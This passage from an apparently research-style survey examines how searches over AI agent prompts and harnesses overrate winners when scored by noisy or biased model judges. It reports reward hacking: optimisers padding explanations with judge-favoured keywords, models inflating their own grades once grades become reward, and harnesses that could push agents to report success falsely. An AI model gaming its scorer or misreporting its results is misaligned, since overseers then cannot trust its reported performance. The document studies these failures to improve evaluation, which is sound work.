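If b′ is unrelated to the first scorer's scores, this is zero, and the second source scores the winner at 1.8 on average. The second source doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. A few lawyers' grades would be noisy, but their errors would not lean in the direction the search selected for. If the second source is another model that also likes confident prose, part of the overrating remains, in proportion to how much the two biases overlap.

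*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for analysts who use a statistical model to choose a treatment. If the model has the wrong form, the estimated benefit can be arbitrarily large while the real benefit is zero, even when the analyst splits the data into separate samples. The construction is stylised, but it shows the same problem, which is that a new sample doesn't correct a wrong model.

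### How large the noise is in practice

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured overrating in searches scored by answer keys instead of a model judge, so the overrating came from noise alone. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed selection set, and Hu and Tang measured the real gain on 600 other questions. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

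Hu and Tang also derived a formula for the overrating of the best of K candidates in one round:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the spread of the measured effects and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. With h² = 0.5, σ = 1.41 and K = 100, the formula gives the 1.8 in the worked example. After an adjustment for the rule that the loop only accepts apparent improvements, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, across 72 changes accepted in the first round. The observed average was 9.1. With 64 questions, the predicted average was 3.8 and the observed average was 3.2. In individual settings the predictions were off by several points, so the formula is good for estimating the rough size of the problem but unreliable for correcting a particular result.

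That acceptance rule matters most when proposals are bad. A change that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation. A loop can therefore record a series of gains while the agent gets worse. Bad proposals were the norm in Hu and Tang's closely monitored runs, where only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

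Standard optimisers have the same problem. GEPA evolves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. When Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best result with 16 validation questions, the validation scores rose by 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang note that these figures don't undermine GEPA's published results, which use separate test sets.

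Harness searches usually test fewer candidates per round, but each measurement is noisy. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a search with two candidates per round accepted three harnesses at scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. When measured again, the same harnesses scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305. Ursekar and colleagues scored identical harnesses twice to see how much the results differed. On command-line tasks, they treat any difference below about 5% of the remaining room for improvement as unresolved. Two of their ten optimiser setups, both using GPT-5.6 Terra, had average gains of 1% and 4% on these tasks, which are below that threshold.

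### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, all of which could affect the contract reviewer.

The first worked example shows regressional Goodhart. The score measures quality plus something else, so selecting for a high score also selects for the other thing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and describes it as probably the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because a statistician can shrink high scores back towards the average. With the numbers above, that means halving the winner's score, which corrects the estimate but doesn't change which design wins.

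Extremal Goodhart happens when the search leaves the range in which the measure worked. Among ordinary memos, longer ones may well be more thorough. But a search that keeps increasing length will eventually produce memos nobody can use, and the old correlation doesn't predict how the judge will score them. This failure is harder to correct because the change can be abrupt.

In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Good memos may quote many clauses because their author read the contract closely. A prompt that demands more quotations will produce them without making the author read more closely.

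Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the measure, for example by writing text in the memo aimed at the grading model. The other three types can occur without any intent to manipulate. A script that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will favor candidates the scorer overrates, even though the script has no model of the scorer's mistakes.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead an optimiser. They compare two reward functions on a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. With J₁ as the average true reward and J₂ as the average proxy reward, the pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

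$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never lowers the true reward. Two policies can still tie on one measure and differ on the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Small omissions are safe only if everything the proxy leaves out is worth no more in total than any one thing it includes.

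That condition is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. This is roughly because averages are linear, so if the proxy and the true reward differ at all in the relative value they assign to two changes, they will rank some mixtures of policies differently.

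The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where a theorem guarantees that a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition to exclude lists of policies whose behavior varies along only a single line. A harness search compares a finite list of designs, but the theorem doesn't show how to find the proxy without knowing the true reward. The proposer also writes the list during the search, so nobody can check the proxy against it in advance.

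The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. In the worked example with endless re-scoring, the scorer still misranks about one pair of designs in five, so it is hackable, yet the search gains 2.0 out of a possible 2.5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a harness search, the natural reference is the harness the search started from.

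### Overoptimisation curves

If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, a longer search always improves the winner's true quality. That quality is 1.1 with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000, although the amount by which the score overestimates it grows just as fast. In experiments, however, true quality sometimes rises and then falls while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the standard curves. Human grades were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they appointed one large reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against an imitator and tracked the gold score. One method was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest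 score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger imitators had a smaller β and so held up better under optimisation.

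They related the curves to Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but with normal noise it cannot make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation. Its gold standard was also a model, so the results leave out any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

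A small change to the worked example produces the same shape. Suppose one design in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer and scores 10, although its true quality is -2. The other designs are as in the first example, with independent errors of standard deviation 1.

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
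| 1,000 | 8.0 | -0.4 |

A short search rarely finds the exploit and mostly benefits from selection. A search of 1,000 candidates finds the exploit about 63% of the time and then selects it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the best-of-n experiment on a model judge. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then judged them without access to the unit tests that determined whether they worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true one. When the judge selected what it rated the best of 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points. The share of selected programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%, much like the worked case in which the covariance is zero. A larger judge from the same family reduced the gap to 38 points. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the gap may not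 carry over to frontier judges.

Zhou also notes that the gap cannot be larger than the share of work that is wrong, because the judge's pass rate cannot exceed 100%. This leaves little room for this kind of inflation when an agent already gets 90% of its tasks right, but a lot when its tasks are near the limit of its ability.

Hu and Tang's GEPA runs provide two points on a curve for searches over prompts. On question sorting with 16 validation questions, 1,000 scoring calls produced a real gain of 19.2 points and an apparent gain of 38.8. After 2,250 calls, the real gain was 18.5 points and the apparent gain about 45. More than doubling the search raised only the apparent gain, even with an exact answer key. In a production system with a model judge, Wahi reports that a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's vocabulary,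 while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi notes that a single step like this is evidence of exploitation but not a measured curve.

Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that the curve of true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to quality.

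### Where the simple model fails

The worked example draws 100 independent candidates, scores them all and stops. Real searches are adaptive, meaning that each candidate is a revision of an earlier winner and is usually scored on the same tasks. This can make a search too cautious as well as too optimistic. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* describes a run in which one lucky score was so high that the search rejected the next eight candidates, although all eight were within the noise. Hu and Tang saw signs of the same effect. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 implied by the model for fresh questions. But the inflation from the early rounds remained, and it was about 14 points after 11 to 20 rounds.

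Adaptation also changes the bias. The example assigns b to each design by chance, but a proposer that reads the judge's critiques can write designs that suit the judge, so b may grow from round to round. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt search that found its judge's sensitivity to keywords even though nothing in the search history indicated it. This happened because imitating the wording was an easier way to raise the score than doing the task better.

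The errors also usually don't follow a normal distribution. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, and a bad edit can break an agent completely. In Hu and Tang's data, occasional disastrous rewrites gave the true effects a long lower tail, and a model that assumed a normal distribution predicted the winner's real advantage less accurately than one that used the observed distribution.

The upper tail of the error matters most for a long search. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the thickness of this tail can determine whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the result roughly as follows: optimisation stays useful if very high quality is more common than very large errors, and can turn harmful if large errors are much more common. A few dozen candidates provide almost no information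 about the tail. The one-in-1,000 exploit in the example above would turn up in only about 6% of searches with 60 candidates, so most pilot runs of that size would show no sign of it.

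## Circularity when one model produces and grades the work

One source of scorer bias is built in when the same model writes the work and grades it. Suppose the contract reviewer's model has learned a wrong rule about which termination clauses a court will enforce, and it writes a memo that wrongly describes a clause as safe. When the same model grades the memo, it applies the same rule and marks the advice as correct. Repeating the grading or testing on new contracts will not expose the mistake.

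### The circularity argument

A generator makes some errors through carelessness, such as skipping a page, and others because it lacks the knowledge to avoid them. A scorer built on the same model can catch the careless errors, but it lacks the same knowledge and so tends to miss the rest. Its approval is then weak evidence that the work is right, because it would probably have approved the work anyway. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

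$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If the scorer passes wrong work as often as right work, the last fraction is 1 and a pass provides no information.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates on questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they passed 71.0% of the wrong answers. Even if a scorer that passed wrong answers at that rate also passed every right one, its approval would raise the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 58%.

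A scorer that is lenient towards every model would produce the same figure, so Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that all six models were more likely to pass their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that passes half of other models' errors would pass about 70% to 90% of its own.

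When the models solved the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, so they were not just deferring to an answer in front of them. Jin and colleagues also let each model revise its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong ended up wrong but approved by the model, and revision corrected at most 6%.

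*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides a generator's errors into those the verifier detects and those it misses, and conjectures that feedback mostly removes the first kind. If the generator is wrong on a share q of tasks and the verifier misses a share β of those errors, the generator will still be wrong on about qβ of tasks however long the loop runs. With q = 20% and β = 71%, that is 14.2% of tasks. This share can be lower if fixing detected errors also fixes some of the missed ones. It can also be high when the verifier is unrelated to the generator but much weaker.

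Models sometimes miss errors that they know enough to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave mistakes in their own output that they would correct if they came from someone else, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Reviewing the work in a fresh context should help with these errors, but perhaps not by much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's reviews had an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it wrote the work, but the difference was not statistically significant. Song's records of the Claude reviews are incomplete, and planted errors are a poor test of gaps in knowledge because the model did not make them itself.

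In a harness search, errors that the scorer misses distort the ranking of designs as well as their scores. A design gets no credit for fixing an error the scorer can't detect, and it scores higher if it replaces detectable errors with undetectable ones.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reply is that a scorer can recognise good work without being able to produce it. Filling in a hard Sudoku grid takes a long search, but checking a completed one only means looking at each row, column and box. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally, without measurements, that the gap is even wider in creative work, where the writer has to find something both good and new and the judge only has to assess one candidate.

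Verifying an answer can also be harder than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many right answers, a generator needs to find only one, but a verifier must be able to separate right from wrong in borderline cases. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures, but hard to determine whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure. Similarly, many different memos about a contract can be acceptable, and the judge has to distinguish them from memos that only look acceptable.

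Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) - P(\text{right})$$

which is the improvement in accuracy if a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier passes 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also passes 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers will be right. If it passes 70% of them, only 66% will be.

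Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes as correct. Gains also depended on the task. The following table combines these results with those of other studies.

| Task | What a check requires | Is checking easier? |
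|---|---|---|
| Sudoku and logic puzzles | Comparing a solution with the rules | Yes |
| School and competition maths | Following a derivation | Usually |
| Matrix multiplication | Mostly repeating the calculation | Little advantage |
| Factual and specialist questions | Knowing the same facts | Little advantage, but disputed |
| Medical images | Seeing the same detail | Little, unless the check is narrow |
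| Expected results for software tests | Working out what the program should do | Possibly the reverse |

The dispute over facts is about earlier work that found no gap on a set of general-knowledge questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that this is because the training data covered those facts heavily, and that a gap does exist for facts in general. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the source of the last row, accepts that checking is usually easier but cites a study in which models were better at writing expected test results than at recognising which ones were correct.

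Even on puzzles and maths, Lu and colleagues found that models gained little from checking their own answers, and the stronger reasoning models gained least. One likely explanation is that these models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a separate self-check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

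The errors that remain in a stronger model's work are also harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the generator's ability largely determines how easily a verifier can spot its errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step solutions to very hard maths problems, found that three commercial models all caught a weaker model's errors more easily than a stronger one's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors.

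Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that systems improve themselves most convincingly when a formal verifier supplies the signal, and least convincingly when the model assesses itself. In a literary translation study they describe, refinement mainly improved fluency and style, with less consistent gains in accuracy. The revised drafts also moved towards the refining model's own habits.

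A designer can sometimes create a gap between producing and grading by asking the grader a smaller question. Jin and colleagues had a model name one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. A fresh call to the same model then examined that detail without seeing either answer, and the result decided the verdict. The share of wrong answers that passed was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that solved the question again. For the contract reviewer, checking a quotation against the contract is a small question of this kind, but checking whether the memo missed a risky clause requires reviewing the whole contract again.

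### Self-preference and real quality

Shared gaps in knowledge are only one reason a scorer may be too generous. Self-preference occurs when a scorer favors its own work. Correlated errors occur when different models make the same mistakes, even if neither favors its own work. Preference leakage occurs when a scorer favors a model that was trained on output from the scorer or a closely related model.

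Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a hidden test. Twelve models judged one another's work and their own. For each judge, the measure was

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{criterion failed, own work})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{criterion failed, unrelated model's work})}$$

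A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. A ratio as high as GPT-5's is possible only because it passed fewer than 5% of the unrelated models' failures. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the work by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of four groups. On the simpler writing instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few differed significantly from 1. On medical conversations, after adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 more points out of 100 than a vote of five other judges did.

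A model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in the pair.

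The 86% could still reflect confusion rather than favoritism, since a model that fails a problem may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore set a baseline by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. This excess was concentrated in larger models. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own inferior answers was 62%, which was 19 points above the baseline, but this result came from only 50 questions.

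*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the latest test and used much newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The average difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and removed two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Labels had a much clearer effect, as the same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another model.

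Much of the measured self-preference reflects either real quality or the difficulty of judging hard questions, but probably not all of it does. The story experiment removed writing style, which may be how a judge recognises its own text. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, and difficulty alone does not easily explain the GPT-5 result on code. Hiding the author's identity from the judge takes little effort and removes the labelling effect.

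Self-preference may matter less in a harness search than in a contest between models. If every candidate design runs on the same model, an equal bonus for that model's work cancels out when the designs are compared. Self-preference becomes a problem if the search can switch models, or if some designs make the text look more like the judge's own. The judge's confusion about hard questions does not cancel out, and retraining the judge against self-preference would not fix it.

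### Correlated errors between different models

Using a different model as the scorer removes literal self-grading, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two multiple-choice leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

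In the same data, when one of these models supplies the answer key, it overrates weaker models because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them, and underrates stronger models because it rejects their right answers to questions it got wrong. Used as the scorer in a search, such a model would penalise designs for outperforming it.

More recent papers also report that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared wrong answers that both gave confidently. However, its comparison covered only 46 science questions, and the overlap it highlights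 was not statistically significant.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem. A badly worded question or one very tempting option can lead many models to the same mistake, whereas a memo can be wrong in many ways. In Song's experiment, where reviewers had to find errors themselves, one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped simply by being a better reviewer than Claude.

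### Preference leakage and the rubric-guided loop

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether a judge favors the new model, called the student, when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. The judge and that model could be the same, one could descend from the other, or both could belong to the same family. Judges favored related students across several models and benchmarks. This bias is harder to notice than ordinary self-preference because the student may have a different name and come from a different company.

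Pombal and colleagues have since found that judges also favor other models from their own family when grading on objective criteria. They add that most models probably share some ancestry through training data, and that there is no settled way to measure it. It is therefore hard to tell how independent two judges from different companies are.

A harness search does not change the model's weights, so it has no student in this sense, but the proposer can influence the agent in a similar way through the prompt. The proposer writes instructions in its own style, the agent follows them, and a judge from the proposer's model family, such as the one in Hugging Face's search, may prefer the result.

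Rao and Callison-Burch used the same structure to improve a model's scientific reviews, with Gemini-3-Flash both grading the reviews and rewriting the instructions. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions instead and Gemini still graded, the final score was 0.86, compared with 0.85 after Gemini's rewrite. This suggests that Gemini did not strongly favor instructions it had written, but the comparison is not clean because the two runs used different reviews and different feedback from Gemini.

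Scores from GPT-5.4-mini also improved, from 0.58 to 0.74, though by less than Gemini's. Both the grader and the reviews had changed, so it is unclear how much each reduced the gain. Both graders used the same ten criteria. If those criteria reward the wrong things, or if both models miss the same factual errors, the second grader will confirm a gain that an expert would not. Ten papers are also too few to measure small differences reliably.

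A training experiment by the same two researchers produced a similar but less certain result. They trained a small Qwen model to follow instructions, using Gemini's rubric scores as the reward. The model's score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039 under Gemini, but they had used the same prompts to pick the best saved version, which tends to inflate the gain. With new responses and GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the score rose by 0.023, which could be due to chance.

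### A model trained on its own grades

In the studies so far, the scorer received no reward for giving high marks. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when it does. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes and ignored food.

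Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They measured the quality of the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, with reinforcement learning adjusting a small set of added weights. There were three conditions:

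- In Control, the model produced an answer and received the external score as its reward.
- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade prompts were identical, so any difference between them came from letting the grade control the reward.

Africa and Ting also proved a simple lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an action $a_w$ is always available and always earns 1. Actions that do the task honestly earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Then, for every situation s and every honest action a,

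$$Q^{*}(s,a_w) - Q^{*}(s,a) \ \ge\ 1 - r_{\text{task}} \ >\ 0$$

Here Q* is the total reward from taking an action and then choosing the actions that earn the most reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. Manipulating every time earns 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. Acting honestly once earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ in that round and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least 1 − $r_{\text{task}}$. If honest summaries earn 0.2, each honest grade therefore lowers the model's reward by 0.8.

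The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it doesn't imply that the work has to get worse. A model could write an excellent summary and give itself full marks. But a bad summary with full marks gets the same reward, so the reward provides no training signal for improving the summaries.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Control is a better benchmark for Selfgrade's accuracy than a perfect score, because word overlap can be low even for a good summary. In the Honest condition, self-grades on summaries were about 0.55 above the measured accuracy, even though the grades earned no reward. The inflation in Selfgrade was about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral reached 75%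 accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and still exaggerate its success.

This experiment trained the model's weights, and the model chose the number that became its reward. In a harness search with a separate grading call, the agent can't set its own score, and nothing trains the grader to be generous. The near-perfect reward on summaries therefore does not predict the result of such a search.

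The lemma does apply if the score includes anything the agent reports about itself, such as a statement that every check passed. The search could then favor a harness that tells the agent to report success, without any change to the weights. The overconfidence in the Honest condition could also carry over because it needed no reward, though both models are small and old. This overconfidence would be most harmful on tasks like summarisation, where a search is most likely to need a model as its judge.

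### When the judge is also part of the system

Grading by a separate model can become circular again if the agent starts using that model. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this happens in search engines. Researchers first verify that a model's relevance judgements agree with people's and use the model to rank competing systems. Developers then build the same kind of judge into their systems, for example to reorder results. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve, but the ranking increasingly rewards agreement with the judge, so an inferior system can reach the top. In an extreme case, if the relevant documents were defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

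A harness search can introduce this circularity by itself, because asking a model to check a draft is an obvious step for a proposer to add. Suppose a contract reviewer gets 20% of its memos wrong, and the judge misses 71% of those errors but never rejects a good memo. The judge's measured error rate is then 5.8%. If a new harness calls the same judge on every draft and successfully corrects every error the judge flags, the true error rate falls to 14.2%, but the measured rate falls to zero. Any other design with the same step will also get a perfect score, so the search can no longer use the scores to find the best one.

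According to the same article, changing the judge's prompt, hiding its criteria or adding judges from other families only delays the problem, because developers can build these measures into their systems too. A model trained on old human ratings has the same weakness. The article therefore recommends collecting new human judgements of the current systems in every evaluation cycle. For a harness search, that means checking the judge again on the winning design's work, since a judge that agreed with lawyers about the original memos may disagree with them about the new ones.

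## How the search learns to exploit its scorer

People usually validate a judge on ordinary work. A search produces unusual work and keeps whatever scores highest, so it is likely to find the cases the validation missed. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising true quality. The known methods exploit the judge's preferences, the software around the judge, or the answers themselves.

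All three could happen to the contract reviewer. A new harness might instruct the agent to fill its memos with phrases that the judge associates with good legal advice. If the scoring program gives unreadable verdicts a middling default score, a harness might win by producing memos that confuse the judge. Or a harness might let the agent find a file of clauses that lawyers have already marked and copy from it. Exploits of the judge's taste are usually the hardest to notice, because the memo looks good and the logs show nothing unusual.

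As with most kinds of Goodhart's law, selection alone is enough to produce this exploitation, without any intention to cheat. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) used no explicit score. Market competition determined which agents' prompts survived, and the prompts evolved towards undesirable behavior even though the agents did not know they were under selection. Intention can still speed up the process, because a model that works out how its grader operates can exploit it without waiting for an exploit to arise by chance.

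How easily an exploit can be removed also depends on what the optimiser can change. When a search changes only prompts or harnesses, the exploit is often visible in the winning design, and a person can delete it. In weight training, an exploit builds up over hundreds or thousands of small updates and becomes part of how the model writes. The evidence from weight training is more dramatic, but it may be a poor guide to a search that tests a few dozen harnesses.

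### A set of production searches

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Vansh Wahi, September 2026) contains the broadest collection of exploits in prompt search. Wahi, an engineer, ran such searches in production for several months. In some searches, one model diagnosed an agent's failures, another rewrote the agent's prompt, and the system kept the new prompt if the pass rate did not fall. Other searches rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores.

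Wahi used ten suites of test cases. Nine covered commercial contracts and compliance, and in the tenth a model rated code quality. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, so one case could move a pass rate by several points. All the agents and judges came from one model family. Each figure comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure but warns against inferring how common each is, since they turned up during other work. The systems are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the numbers.

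### Exploits of the judge's taste

This type of exploit relies on a lenient judge. On the code suite, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with those of experts on the same five-point scale. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 for robustness, but the expert gave it 1. In another program, parts of the user interface kept listening for events after they had closed, so memory use grew and old code kept running. The judge gave this program 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

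A third program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and described the error handling as defensive, mistaking a serious fault for a safety feature. Since the judge had already identified the error-handling code, an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

Judges can also be strict about the wrong things. One contract clause had an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. If a search relied on verdicts like this, it would favor prompts that make the agent look for typos over prompts that make it look for bad terms.

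Wahi's keyword case, mentioned above, shows how a search can exploit such a weakness. The compliance suites graded separately whether the agent classified a clause correctly, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge of explanations was sensitive to particular terms, so the optimiser added a fixed preamble full of those terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision.

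The original 23.1% was probably too low. In another case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but gave different reasons, and the judge failed the agent because its answer lacked an expected phrase. Some of the 57-point rise may therefore come from the judge accepting sound explanations of a kind it had wrongly rejected before. Even so, the search had learned to supply the expected phrases whether or not the reasoning was sound.

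Wahi compares this case to *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged college application essays. It started from 23 essays by people and alternated between the two roles for five rounds, following the same rubric in both. Three human annotators, drawn from a pool of 23 with a background in the humanities, graded each version separately. The model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round.

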